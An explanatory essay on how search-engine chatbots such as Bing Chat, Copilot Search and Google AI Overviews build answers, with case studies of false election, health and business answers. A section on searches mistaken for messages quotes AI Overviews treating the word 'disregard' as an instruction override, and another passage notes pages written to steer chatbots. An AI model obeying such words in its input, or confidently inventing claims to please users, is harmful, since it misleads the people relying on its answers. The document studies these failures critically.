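# Misinformation and disinformation from chatbots in search engines

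## How a chatbot inside a search engine answers a question

A search chatbot searches the web and writes an answer with a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Google followed, and written answers now appear above the links on results pages that billions of people use. Many of these answers are correct and save time. Others contain false statements, cite pages that do not support their claims, or repeat a falsehood that somebody published in the hope that a machine would pick it up. Where these errors enter depends on how the software assembles an answer.

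### What the reader hands over

An older search engine returns a ranked list of links. If someone searches for whether a passport that expires in May can be used for a trip to Japan in March, the list might include a government ministry, an airline, a travel agent and a forum thread. The reader can see who published each result, open two or three, and notice if they disagree. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes this as a division of labour in which Google chose which pages to show, and users chose which to read and whom to trust.

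When a chatbot writes the answer, it also does most of the evaluation that the user would otherwise do. It selects the pages, takes some statements from them and leaves others out, and settles any disagreement between them, often without mentioning it. The user gets a paragraph or two with links. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes this as shifting the work of selecting and evaluating sources from the user to Gemini, Google's language model.

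A chatbot can save the reader work by combining several sources into one answer. Agnoli and colleagues put some 3,600 health questions to Google in September 2026, and the answers averaged 283 words. Those that cited sources cited 8.5 on average, while earlier research suggests that people look at only the first three to five results in a list. A person can also ask one long, detailed question instead of running several searches. But a sentence drawn from a ministry looks the same in the answer as one drawn from a forum, so a reader who wants to tell them apart still has to follow the links, which the answer was supposed to make unnecessary.

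### The steps

Without other sources, a language model answers from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This works poorly for a search engine because the parameters contain no information about events after training ends, and the answer comes with no page that a reader could check. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents relevant to the question and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from the documents. Microsoft calls this "grounding". The answer still depends partly on training, which enables the model to read and write, and the model can still draw on information in its parameters.

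Bing's original design, which Microsoft named Prometheus, is a convenient example because the company described it in some detail. *Building the New Bing*, a post that Microsoft's search chief Jordi Ribas wrote two weeks into the first public trial, describes several components working together: Bing's existing index and ranking system, a GPT language model from OpenAI (GPT-4, as Microsoft later confirmed), and software called the Bing Orchestrator that runs between them. The post calls Prometheus an "AI model", which is a bit misleading. The phrase in Microsoft's launch announcement, "collection of capabilities and techniques", is looser and better.

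Before any of this runs, the search engine has to determine whether to give a written answer at all. In a report to the European Union on its handling of disinformation, Microsoft (2026) describes checks on both the user's question and the generated text. If either seems likely to produce misleading or low-quality information, Copilot Search, the current form of Bing's chatbot on the results page, can withhold the answer, steer the user to another topic, or show ordinary links instead. Microsoft also restricts generated answers on some election topics. Google says it shows an AI summary where it adds something to the ordinary results and where the company has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It withholds summaries on sensitive, dangerous or fast-moving subjects. Xu and colleagues saw a summary on 13.7% of the trending searches they tried, and on 64.7% of those phrased as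 questions.

Next, the system rewrites the question. People talk to a chatbot in full sentences and refer back to what they asked earlier, which doesn't suit a search index. So the Orchestrator and the GPT model produce what Microsoft calls internal queries, which the user does not see. The passport question might turn into one query about Japan's rules on passport validity and another about airlines' requirements. Prometheus generates these queries iteratively, so the results of one round can shape the next. According to a Microsoft support page, the workplace version of Copilot similarly turns the user's prompt into a short query and sends it to Bing. If the rewritten query drops the word "March", or treats an assumption in the question as fact, every later step works from the altered version.

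The queries then go to the search engine, which returns a ranked list of pages. Microsoft says Bing uses the same ranking algorithms for its list of links and its generated answers. The ranking includes a quality and credibility score based on what kinds of sites link to a page, whether the page separates fact from opinion, whether it attacks or demeans people, and whether it discloses its owner and sources. Microsoft also uses ratings from fact-checkers in the ranking. These are mostly judgements about a whole site or page, so they make a false sentence less likely to appear but do not establish whether a particular sentence is true.

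Google uses a related but looser arrangement, in which a custom version of Gemini works alongside the company's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the websites cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

The model receives only some of the text that the search finds. In a common version of retrieval-augmented generation, software cuts pages into passages, converts each passage and the query into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. It is not publicly known whether Bing uses this method. In a 2023 post, Microsoft said it planned to send the model four times as much grounding data to make answers more accurate, but did not give the original amount. A passage also reaches the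 model without most of the surrounding text, so a line about passport validity may be missing the heading that limited it to diplomats.

The model then uses the question, the earlier conversation and the selected passages to write an answer one small piece of text at a time, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. It rephrases and merges the passages and adds connecting words, so the answer reads smoothly but can mean something that none of the passages meant. In its chatbot's first weeks, Microsoft found that very long chats could make answers less accurate or give them a tone the company had not intended, so it capped the length of conversations.

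The last step is to attach the citations. Prometheus places links inside the sentences of the answer so that a reader can open the source and verify the statement. It also adds ready-made items from Bing, such as weather, share prices or sports results. Google's summaries carry links as well, and Xu and colleagues say the intention is to let a reader trace every claim to a page the system fetched. But of the 3,481 summaries that Agnoli and colleagues collected, 327 cited no source.

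### What the companies have not disclosed

Microsoft's account of Prometheus has enough detail to diagram the system but not to predict its answers. It leaves out the number of internal queries, the number of pages fetched and the rule for choosing passages. It also leaves out how a link is matched to a particular sentence, which seems to me the most important omission. The model might produce the link while writing, from the passage it is using, or a separate program might look afterwards for a page that resembles the finished sentence. In the second case, the citation would show only that a similar page exists, and the sentence could have come from somewhere else, including the model's training. The account is also nearly four years old, and Microsoft has rebuilt the product more than once since.

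Google explains in general terms when it shows a summary, but it does not publish the criteria or thresholds it uses, or the list of topics on which it withholds summaries. Xu and colleagues conclude that outsiders can learn the rules only by running many searches and recording the results. Nearly everything outsiders know about the accuracy of search chatbots comes from tests of this kind, which record the question and the answer but none of the steps in between.

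### Chatbots that people open and summaries that appear unasked

When Microsoft was working out how to fit GPT into Bing, some staff wanted to keep the familiar results page and add the generated answer to it, where it would compete for space like any other result. Others wanted to replace the page with a conversation. Microsoft noticed that the two groups were arguing from different examples. The first group had in mind people looking for a particular website, and the second had in mind people planning a holiday or a large purchase. Microsoft built both designs and let users switch between them.

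Someone who opens a chatbot has chosen to ask a machine, and probably knows it. An AI summary, however, appears above the links after an ordinary search, and Xu and colleagues suspect that many people who read one do not realise that a machine wrote it. The companies do label the summaries, but readers may not take in the labels. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing Testing Copilot Search* (2025) shows an early test version of Copilot Search, with the summary labelled at the top as generated by AI from several online sources.

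Queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, are about three times as long as traditional search queries, according to figures from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kanchwala reported the figures in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, along with the company's third-quarter results for 2026. A longer question gives the software more to work with, but it also gives the user more room to include a false assumption.

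### From Bing Chat to the end of 2026

Microsoft launched its chatbot on 7 February 2023 as part of "the new Bing", and it soon became known as Bing Chat. In November 2023 the company renamed it Copilot, a name it was also giving to AI tools in Windows, Office and elsewhere. During 2024 Bing began showing some users whole results pages that a model had composed, under the name Bing Generative Search. Copilot Search came next, and Search Engine Journal describes it as building on that trial. Windows Latest's *Bing AI search rolls out* (2025) reported that it arrived at the start of April 2025, and Microsoft announced it as part of the company's fiftieth anniversary.

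Google introduced AI Overviews, its AI summaries, to the American public in May 2024. They were available in seven countries that year and 229 by 2025, according to Xu and colleagues. In October 2024, OpenAI added web search to its chatbot, ChatGPT, which already had a huge audience. Google then built a conversational search, AI Mode, which was still limited to paying subscribers in the United States in the spring of 2025. The company expanded it globally that October.

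The two designs have since become less distinct at Google. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience.

In about September 2026, Microsoft renamed Bing's Copilot Search box "AI Overviews", the same name as Google's product. By late November it was testing the old name again. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Bing Testing Renaming AI Overviews To Copilot Search Again* that the same search showed a different name in each of two browsers, though the boxes did the same thing. Microsoft had also tested "AI Mode", another Google name, for the Copilot tab at the top of the page, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Microsoft Bing Testing Replacing Copilot Name With AI Mode In Search Tabs*. It was also testing another box, labelled "AI-Generated answer", which Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing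 AI Generated Answer Snippet*, thought was distinct from the existing ones. "Copilot Search" remains the clearer name for Microsoft's summaries, since "AI Overviews" on its own nearly always refers to Google's.

Bing users can hide the Copilot answers with a browser extension that Microsoft released in June 2026. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft finally realizes not everyone wants Copilot AI in Bing Search*, called it a "kill switch". By November, Bing also had a tab for web results alone. The generated answers are nonetheless becoming a more settled part of the business. In November, Microsoft confirmed that it now places advertisements inside them, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Microsoft Ads In AI Overviews on Bing*.

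### How many people see the answers

Google's AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, and AI Mode had more than 1 billion, according to *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). Both figures are Google's own counts of users rather than answers, so a person who glances at one summary a month may well count the same as one who reads ten a day.

Bing has fewer users than Google. Microsoft (2026) told investors in April that Bing had reached 1 billion monthly users for the first time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing* (2026) reported that a Microsoft employee later confirmed this counted only humans, not AI agents. The figure includes everyone who uses Bing, whether or not they see a generated answer, and Google's summaries still reach two and a half times as many people. The closest figure for Microsoft's chatbots is the 150 million monthly users that Microsoft reported for the whole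 Copilot family in the quarter to September 2025. That total includes tools for programmers and office workers, so it doesn't show how many people read generated answers on Bing.

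## Error, misinformation and disinformation when a machine writes the answer

When a search chatbot gives a false answer, people may call it an error, a hallucination, misinformation or disinformation. "Disinformation" implies that somebody meant to deceive, while "error" describes only the statement.

A factual error is a false statement, even if a cited page supports it. A page supports a statement if it makes the same claim. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. It includes true statements that mislead. Disinformation is false or misleading information that somebody makes or spreads to deceive people.

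Some authors use "misinformation" more narrowly. *Fake News and Misinformation* reserves it for misleading content that people produce or share without intending to mislead, and *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) applies a similar restriction to the output of language models. Under this definition, nobody can call an answer misinformation without knowing the intent behind it. That makes the term hard to apply to search, where outsiders see the answer but not how the software arrived at it. The broader definition lets them establish that an answer misleads before asking whether anyone meant to deceive.

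Search chatbots clearly produce factual errors and misinformation. It is less clear whether they can produce disinformation.

### Whether a program without intentions can disinform

One argument holds that nothing a language model writes is disinformation, because disinformation requires an intent to deceive and a model has no intentions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which describes a large set of tests for such models, similarly defines disinformation as requiring an actor who intends to deceive or influence people, and it treats the model as a tool that the actor might use.

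Philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions. Even if the models have none, what they write could still be disinformation if the intent can belong to someone other than the model, or if disinformation doesn't require intent at all.

Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, denies that disinformation must be intended to mislead. Fallis defines it as misleading information that has the function of misleading someone. A thing can acquire a function by design, as a chair does, or because its effects keep it going, as with a heart that evolved to pump blood. Most lies acquire their function by design. As an example of the other kind, Fallis describes birds and squirrels that sometimes make alarm calls when no predator is near. The other animals run away, and the caller eats the food they leave behind. The caller need not intend to create a false belief, but it benefits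 because the others are misled. Fallis applies the same reasoning to websites that attract readers with conspiracy theories, even if the people spreading the theories believe them.

On this account, a chatbot could disinform if somebody systematically benefited from its answers being misleading. Microsoft and Google benefit when people use their answers, but that benefit doesn't depend on the answers being misleading. If Bing gives the wrong date for an election, Microsoft gains nothing more than it would have from giving the right one. The case is closer to the *Chicago Tribune*'s headline "Dewey Defeats Truman", which Fallis counts as an honest mistake.

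The case for applying the definition to an answer's tone of certainty is stronger. Wyatt's talk on language models and truth, *Output first*, quotes OpenAI's 2025 argument that standard training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Guessing earns that reward because some guesses are right, not because the wrong ones mislead. But if a company found that confident guesses kept users while admissions of ignorance drove them away, and tuned its chatbot accordingly, it would be profiting from a false impression of certainty, which is close to what Fallis describes. Showing that a company had done this would take evidence from inside it.

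Simion and Kelp (2026), in *On Conceptual Disinformation*, argue that disinformation requires neither an intention nor a function to mislead, and give black-box AI as one example. Simion had earlier defined disinformation as content that generates ignorance, which would include almost any believable error by a chatbot. Ausili (2025), in *The inseparable link between disinformation and attitudes*, objects that this definition is too broad because it ignores the intentions of those who create and spread the content. That objection is persuasive for search, because a wrong answer that came from a careless summary needs a different remedy from one that came from a propaganda campaign.

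Another reply is that disinformation requires intent, but the intent can be a third party's. Fallis describes a press secretary who innocently passes on a boss's deception. The statement is still disinformation because the boss intends to mislead the public. A chatbot that retrieves and repeats a fabricated story is in the secretary's position, and its lack of a mind makes no difference. Some people now write pages specifically for chatbots to find.

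This reply works only if the deceiver's claim reaches the chatbot's answer more or less intact. If the model combines a fabricated story with a genuine report into a claim that neither contained, the fabricator may not have intended that claim. An answer that describes the story and explains that it is false passes on no deception. *Information hazards as activity and content* suggests distinguishing activities, which involve intentions, from content, which does not. The fabricator is engaged in disinformation as an activity, and the sentence in the chatbot's answer is misinformation as content. Much of the disagreement is then about whether the word "disinformation" should describe the activity or the content.

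### A company that knows about the errors

The people who run a chatbot can learn that it is misleading users, even if the program cannot. Fallis argues that information can become disinformation through an omission. If its source sees that people are misled and has a chance to correct them but does not, they are no longer misled by accident.

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) offers a test of this argument. The two organisations, which investigate the social effects of algorithms, questioned Bing Chat about elections in Switzerland and in the German states of Bavaria and Hesse, and found factual errors in nearly a third of the answers they graded. In early October 2023 they gave Microsoft six questions that Bing Chat had answered badly. Microsoft replied that it had corrected some of the answers.

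About a month later the researchers tried again, using those questions and others that Microsoft had not seen. Some answers had improved. The chatbot gave correct polling figures for Bavaria, and it no longer confused an antisemitic leaflet at the centre of a Bavarian scandal with one about the coronavirus. It had earlier recommended extremist channels on the messaging service Telegram. Now it refused to answer that question, replying in English although the researchers had asked in German. But when they asked it to explain corruption allegations against particular politicians, it invented a story in two of three attempts. Its cited sources included AlgorithmWatch's press release about Bing Chat's errors.

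Microsoft therefore knew that this type of question produced false accusations, but its chatbot kept answering it. This still differs from Fallis's example, in which the source fails to correct a particular statement. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics found that the chatbot never invented the same scandal twice when a question was repeated, so Microsoft had no single statement to withdraw. It could have blocked the question, as it apparently did with Telegram. Its failure to do so looks more like negligence than deceit, whatever a court might decide. The charge of disinformation would be stronger if the chatbot kept making the same false claim about the same person after a complaint.

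### Indifference to truth

There may be another category between the honest mistake and the lie. Wyatt traces the recent debate about it to "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), by the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater. They take the term "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to pay some attention to the truth to hide it. The three call bullshit "soft" if it involves only indifference to the truth, and "hard" if the speaker also means to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They conclude that language models produce at least the soft kind.

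On this view, a model's correct answers are as much bullshit as its false ones, because it produces both with the same indifference to the truth. Gunkel and Coghlan, in a 2025 reply described by Wyatt, find this implausible. Developers tune some models for correctness, and these appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. The comparison also treats the program too much like a person, since a human bullshitter could care about the truth and it is doubtful that a language model could. They would judge the output instead. A list of nonexistent academic articles would be bullshit, but a useful critique of a draft would not, even if the same kind of program wrote both. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, also finds that the original argument has implausible implications, and calls its broader aims incoherent.

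The charge of indifference to truth is weaker against a search chatbot than against a language model working alone, because Bing's credibility scores and checks on answers favour true statements, if imperfectly. But Hicks and his co-authors are right that readers can tell little about whether an answer is correct from how fluent it is, because the model can write a false answer just as fluently.

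### The dispute over "hallucination"

A language model's false statements are usually called "hallucinations", but the word has no settled meaning. According to AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, OpenAI first used it for making up facts, and later for content that is nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources. In the 2025 statement that Wyatt quotes, OpenAI used it for a confident answer that isn't true. A search chatbot that accurately repeats a false claim from a web page is hallucinating only by the 2025 definition, because it has made nothing up and its answer matches the source.

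AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics reject the word "hallucination" altogether because it likens software to a person with a temporary false perception, when the errors are frequent and have structural causes. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* similarly objects that the word presents errors as defects in something that usually works, when the system is acting as designed. The model does write correct and false sentences by the same method, but "as designed" goes too far for a search chatbot, since much of its design is there to prevent false answers.

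AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics also appeal to Rice's theorem to argue that errors are inevitable. This argument is weak because the theorem rules out a general method for deciding certain questions about the behaviour of every possible program. We can't infer from it how often a particular chatbot will get an election date wrong.

Their more practical complaint is that "hallucination" covers two kinds of error that affect readers differently. They use "factual error" instead, and divide it in their codebook for grading Bing Chat's answers. The examples below are invented, and all answer the question "Why are people criticising this candidate?"

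| Category | Label | An answer that would fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual error | Misleading | Describes a real dispute but gets the candidate's part in it wrong |
| Factual error | Nonsensical | Describes a scandal that never happened |
| Evasion | Refusal | Declines to answer |
| Evasion | Deflection | Explains how parties choose their candidates |
| Evasion | Shield | Describes the dispute correctly but warns that the information may be incomplete |
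| Evasion | Refuses question framing | Discusses what would count as fair criticism |
| Political imbalance | Political imbalance | Gives only a rival party's account |

An answer with any factual error counts as false, including one that also contains an evasion such as a disclaimer. An answer counts as "absolutely accurate" only if it contains neither an error nor an evasion, so even a correct answer with a sensible warning falls short. Graders can also mark an answer in any of the other categories as politically imbalanced.

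AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics argue that public debate pays too much attention to absurd errors and too little to plausible ones. A reader who is told that an election is on 31 September knows to look elsewhere, but one who is given a Sunday one week too late may miss the vote. Bing Chat often named Volker Bouffier as the conservative CDU's lead candidate in Hesse, more than a year after he retired from politics. He had been the state's prime minister, so the answer would have looked right to anyone who vaguely remembered his name.

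The codebook doesn't quite separate plausible errors from absurd ones, however. It defines nonsensical errors as entirely made up, and the category rests on the assumption that readers can easily recognise them. But Bing Chat made up a story that a Swiss politician on the board of an airline had a conflict of interest over a carbon tax on flights, and nothing about that story is absurd. The danger to a reader depends less on how much of an answer the chatbot invented than on whether the reader has any reason to doubt it.

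### Five hard cases

**A faithful summary of a false page** is misinformation, a factual error with a supporting citation. Whether it is also disinformation depends on why someone published the false claim. A chatbot that relied on the *Tribune*'s 1948 headline would be repeating an honest mistake. Adding "according to the *Tribune*" would make the sentence literally true, but it would still mislead a reader who wanted to know who won the election.

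A true answer can be misinformation if it misleads by leaving out a vital caveat. For example, someone who takes blood thinners might ask a chatbot what helps with back pain, and it might recommend ibuprofen without mentioning the risk of bleeding. Ibuprofen does relieve back pain, so the answer may contain no factual error, but it is misleading without the warning. Fallis holds that true statements can even be disinformation, and gives the example of an advertisement that showed a real demonstration of one roach killer beating another, using roaches bred to resist the competitor's poison. A chatbot's accidental omission is not disinformation, but a seller who left out the bleeding warning to deceive customers would be spreading it.

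In a milder example from the election study, Bing Chat was asked for the candidates of the SVP, a Swiss party, and listed only those in Aargau, the first canton in the alphabet. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics discuss this among the factual errors, which is reasonable if the answer presented the list as complete, although each name on it could have been correct.

An outdated answer to a question about the present is a factual error, even if the cited page was correct when it was written. It is misinformation, but normally nobody intended to deceive. Dating the information would make the answer true, though perhaps not very useful. Chatbots can also give outdated answers when newer information is available. Bing Chat named outdated candidates for the Hesse state election on 21 August 2023, the right ones three days later, and outdated ones again the following week.

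**Satire reported as fact.** Satirists know their claims are false but expect readers to know it too, so Fallis does not count satire as disinformation, even when it fools people. Iran's state news agency once reported a joke from *The Onion* about a Gallup poll as if the poll were real. A chatbot that did the same would produce a factual error and misinformation. Its citation would also be misleading, because the claim appears on the cited page only as a joke. According to Fallis, the story would become disinformation if the satirists began defending it as true.

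A chatbot can repeat a claim that a state outlet invented and cite that outlet as its source. One example is the false accusation of genocide in the Donbas, a region of eastern Ukraine. The fact-checking site StopFake describes a 2023 study in which researchers asked Bing Chat, Google's Bard and Perplexity questions based on Russian disinformation. This accusation was among the most common subjects of incorrect answers. If a chatbot repeats it as fact, the answer is both a factual error and misinformation. It also carries disinformation, because the people who invented the claim meant to deceive, even though the program did not. The citation may still be accurate, because the outlet does make the claim.

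## How a false answer arises, step by step

Readers usually can't tell where a false answer went wrong. The search may have found a bad page, or the model may have misstated a good one, and the resulting answers can look the same. Sometimes, though, the question, the answer and the cited pages together are enough to show which step failed.

### Searches mistaken for messages

On 22 May 2026, people who typed "disregard" into Google to look up its meaning got a reply instead of a definition: "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh." Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reported similar trouble with "remember", "forget", "start" and other words. Adding "definition" to the search didn't seem to help. Google acknowledged that AI Overviews were misinterpreting "some action-related queries" and promised a fix. According to NDTV, the company said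 the fault was unrelated to the search changes it had announced three days earlier.

A month later, a search for "you mean a lot to me" produced "the feeling is mutual". Mehta (2026) tried other affectionate phrases in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* and found that generic ones were more likely to prompt such replies than particular sayings or idioms. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* that in October, AI Overviews were still answering some searches by suggesting that the user's "message" might be a typo or random keyboard input.

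Google has not explained the cause in detail. A likely cause is that a language model receives its instructions and the user's words as a single text, with little except the wording to show which parts are commands. A lone verb such as "ignore" looks like a command. The check on whether to write a summary should also have prevented one, since Google already had a dictionary box for these searches.

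These answers leave nobody with a false belief. A more serious fault occurs when the software changes the meaning of a question while rewriting it for the search index, because the answer then looks normal. *From Logs to Faults* (2026), which presents a program for finding the faulty stage in a retrieval system, adds this kind of rewrite to an existing list of faults. Conversation brings a further risk. Google warns in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that AI Mode may carry context from one question into an unrelated one, or lose it between a question and its follow-up.

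### Joke pages and old pages

The best-known errors of this kind date from May 2024, shortly after Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States. One summary suggested glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and another answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" as if it were serious. Google (2024) traced the glue to a discussion forum and the rocks to a piece of satire. Hardly anyone had searched for the rocks question before, and hardly any page discussed it seriously, which made it a data void, a topic on which little reliable material exists. The satire also appeared on the website of a geological software company, where a ranking system would probably score it as more credible than on a humour site.

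In both cases the model seems to have repeated its source fairly accurately, and the mistake was to treat that source as advice. Google responded by limiting satire and forum posts in the summaries and improving its detection of nonsensical questions. It also pointed out that many of the screenshots then circulating were fake, including some about smoking during pregnancy.

Outdated pages are harder to catch because they contain nothing odd. On 24 August 2023, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Bing Chat who would be elected that year to the Federal Council, Switzerland's government. It replied that the next election would take place on 7 December 2022 and named the two people who had won it. Its main source was a government page about the 2022 election. The page was probably correct, but the chatbot had not compared the page's date with the current date.

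*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) describes a more recent example involving GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of three OpenAI models in its generation. The researchers told Luna that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, restricted to PayPal's own website, and opened none of the 18 results. It confirmed the claim, citing an old article on the site, although Enrique Lores had taken over as chief executive on 1 March.

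The query probably contributed to this error, because it contained Chriss's name and the word "CEO", and such a search favours pages from when Chriss held the job. A credibility score would not have helped, since PayPal's website is about as authoritative as a source on PayPal's management can be.

### Snippets in place of pages

Luna did not open a page, although it could have. To find out how much this matters, Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as footballers' clubs, company figures and the wording of drug labels. Each fact had an old value and a current one, so the researchers could recognise outdated answers.

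When Luna used its own web search, 53.6% of its answers came from the snippets on the results page, without it opening any of the results. The researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of other models the same stored list of ten results for each fact. Answers based on snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. For questions about sport, the figures for the other models were 20.2% and 2.1%.

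These percentages don't prove that skipping the page causes the error. The weakest model in the study, qwen3-8b, also opened the fewest pages, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models. In a second, more convincing test, Walters and colleagues took 50 outdated claims about sport and put the relevant Wikipedia page directly into the prompt. With the page supplied, gemma-4-31b accepted none of the claims, down from 14 when it had to find the page itself. But qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16.

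It is unclear how far this applies to Copilot Search or AI Overviews, which may pass more of each page to their models.

### True facts in the wrong combination

Suppose a surgeon in Leeds has the same name as a man in Bristol who went to prison for fraud. A search for the name returns pages about both, and the passages that reach the model may leave out the town, age or middle name that would distinguish them. The model then writes that the surgeon went to prison for fraud. Each half of that statement is true of one of the two people, and each may have an accurate citation. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this "entity conflation" and discusses it alongside two German court rulings on who is responsible for such statements.

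Chatbots can confuse events in the same way. Bing Chat, for example, confused the antisemitic leaflet in the Bavarian scandal with one about the coronavirus. Its answer correctly named the politician, Hubert Aiwanger, and correctly described a leaflet affair and a political crisis shortly before an election. But it said that Aiwanger had sent the leaflet to party members in July 2023, when the real one dated from his schooldays, more than thirty years earlier.

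Numbers are especially easy to mix up because a figure alone doesn't show where it came from. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics found answers that presented polls from several sources as a single set. Even when Bing Chat used only one source, its figures often differed from those on the linked page, and it sometimes put the parties in a different order.

Search Engine Land lists several comparable mistakes in Google's summaries, taken from an analysis by *The New York Times*. One summary gave the right age at death for Dick Drago, a baseball player, but the wrong date. Another said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986, and the pages it cited either conflicted or did not support the claim. Google objected that the analysis used a flawed benchmark and didn't reflect what people search for. That objection concerns the overall error rate, and these answers could be wrong whatever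 the rate is. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis that found one claim in nine to be unsupported.

### Gaps that the model fills

In November 2023, researchers asked Bing Chat to name candidates of the FDP, a Swiss party, from every canton. It claimed that nine of the 26 cantons had no FDP candidates. For each of the other 17 it named one person, and it described all 17 as members of the National Council and 15 of them as president of the FDP in their canton. It cited the same Wikipedia page of election results for nearly everything.

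That pattern is very unlikely to have come from the page. A language model continues the pattern of the text so far, so after a few entries in the form "member of the National Council and president of the FDP in this canton", the most likely next entry has the same form. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics confirm that the chatbot had serious trouble matching Swiss candidates to their parties and cantons, and that some of its claims about missing candidates were false.

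The invented corruption stories seem to have arisen in a similar way. In one, Bing Chat accused a Swiss member of parliament of taking money from a pharmaceutical lobby, and added an anonymous informant, a firm denial and an unfinished parliamentary inquiry. Its five links led to pages such as the politician's Wikipedia entry and website, and a news report about sexual offences law. The search had apparently found material about the politician but none about corruption. The chatbot had been asked to explain the allegations, and the model produced what a news story about allegations usually contains.

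A model can also answer from what it learned in training when the fetched pages contradict it. Walters and colleagues looked for this in three models by asking about footballers who had changed clubs and supplying a page that named the new club. They converted each model's internal state at each layer of processing into a ranking of possible answers. When qwen3-8b answered wrongly, the new club ranked above the old one in some earlier layers, but the old one ranked higher in the final layers. In gemma-4-31b, the old club ranked higher throughout.

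The models appear to have favored what they learned in training over the evidence, but the prompts also stated that the player was still at the old club, so the experiment can't separate the influence of training from that of the false claim. The researchers also did not alter the models' internal states to test whether competition between memory and evidence caused the errors.

Relying more on the fetched text does not always prevent false answers. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) traced how information moved through a model when relevant evidence was available. In wrong answers, the fetched text dominated and the question had little influence on what the model took from it. Such a model could copy a poll figure correctly but attach it to the wrong election.

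### A caveat that gets lost

In January 2026, after an investigation by *The Guardian*, Google removed its AI Overviews for two searches about the normal range of liver blood tests, Gizmodo reported. The summaries gave plenty of numbers but, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, did not explain that the normal range depends on things like age, sex, ethnicity and medication. Someone with liver disease could compare a test result with the wrong range, feel reassured and put off seeing a doctor.

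The caveat could have disappeared at one of two steps. A medical page may put its ranges in a table and the explanation in a paragraph underneath, and the search system may pass only the table to the model. Or the model may receive both and leave out the explanation for brevity. The finished summary looks the same in both cases, but the first problem calls for better selection of passages and the second for different instructions or training.

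Google disputed the investigation. Search Engine Journal reported that the company called many of the examples "incomplete screenshots" and said the summaries linked to reputable sources. A complete screenshot might well have shown a missing caveat. The links are a weaker defence, because readers who don't know that anything is missing have no particular reason to follow them. After the removal, the two searches showed short excerpts from ordinary results, which can also omit caveats.

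### The Freie Wähler at 4%

Bavaria held a state election on 8 October 2023. On 12 September, researchers asked Bing Chat about the three most recent polls, and it put the Freie Wähler ("Free Voters"), Aiwanger's party, at 4%. AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT and Co* reports that forecasts that day gave the party between 12% and 17%. Parties need 5% to enter the Bavarian parliament, so Bing Chat's figure implied that a governing party would lose all its seats.

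Any of several steps could have produced the figure:

| Step | How it could lead to 4% | Evidence that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting the question | The query loses "Bavaria" or "last three" | The query that the software sent to Bing |
| Fetching pages | The search returns old polls, or polls for Hesse, where the party is much weaker | Dated copies of the fetched pages |
| Choosing passages | Part of a table arrives without its party names | The exact text that the model received |
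| Writing the answer | The model gives the party somebody else's figure, or calculates badly | Correct figures in that text, and different errors when the model reads it again |
| Relying on memory | The model uses polls from its training data | The same figure with search switched off, or an answer that stays the same when someone edits the passages |

Attaching the citations comes too late to produce the number, though a good link would have helped a reader to catch it.

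AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics also reproduce an answer to the same question from four days earlier. It listed figures presented as averages of the last three polls: 40.0% for the conservative CSU, 18.7% for the Greens, 12.7% for the SPD, 6.7% for the Freie Wähler, 5.3% for the AfD, 5.0% for the FDP, 3.0% for the Left and 8.7% for others. The answer had no links. It also included the false claim that the Freie Wähler had lost a lot of support because of the leaflet affair, when they had gained support.

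Bing Chat may well have averaged three real sets of poll figures that were out of date or belonged to another election, and then explained the low result with a current news story. All eight figures end in .0, .3 or .7, as an average of three whole numbers must when rounded to one decimal place. Undoing the rounding and multiplying by three gives eight totals that add up to exactly 300, as they would for three complete polls. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a model trained on many tables of averages might imitate the pattern.

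Even if that is right, it doesn't fully explain what happened on 12 September. One outdated page, processed the same way both times, would have given the same number twice. Bing Chat put the party at 6.7% and then at 4%, so it must have fetched something different or processed it differently. It answered correctly three of the 12 times the researchers asked about the latest polls in Bavaria.

Microsoft told AlgorithmWatch that it had improved accuracy, "with the system now creating responses based on search results" and using content from the top ones. This suggests that some earlier answers had drawn on lower-ranked pages or on the model's memory. The statement is weak evidence, though, because it came from a press office and Microsoft had described Bing Chat as grounded in search results since its launch.

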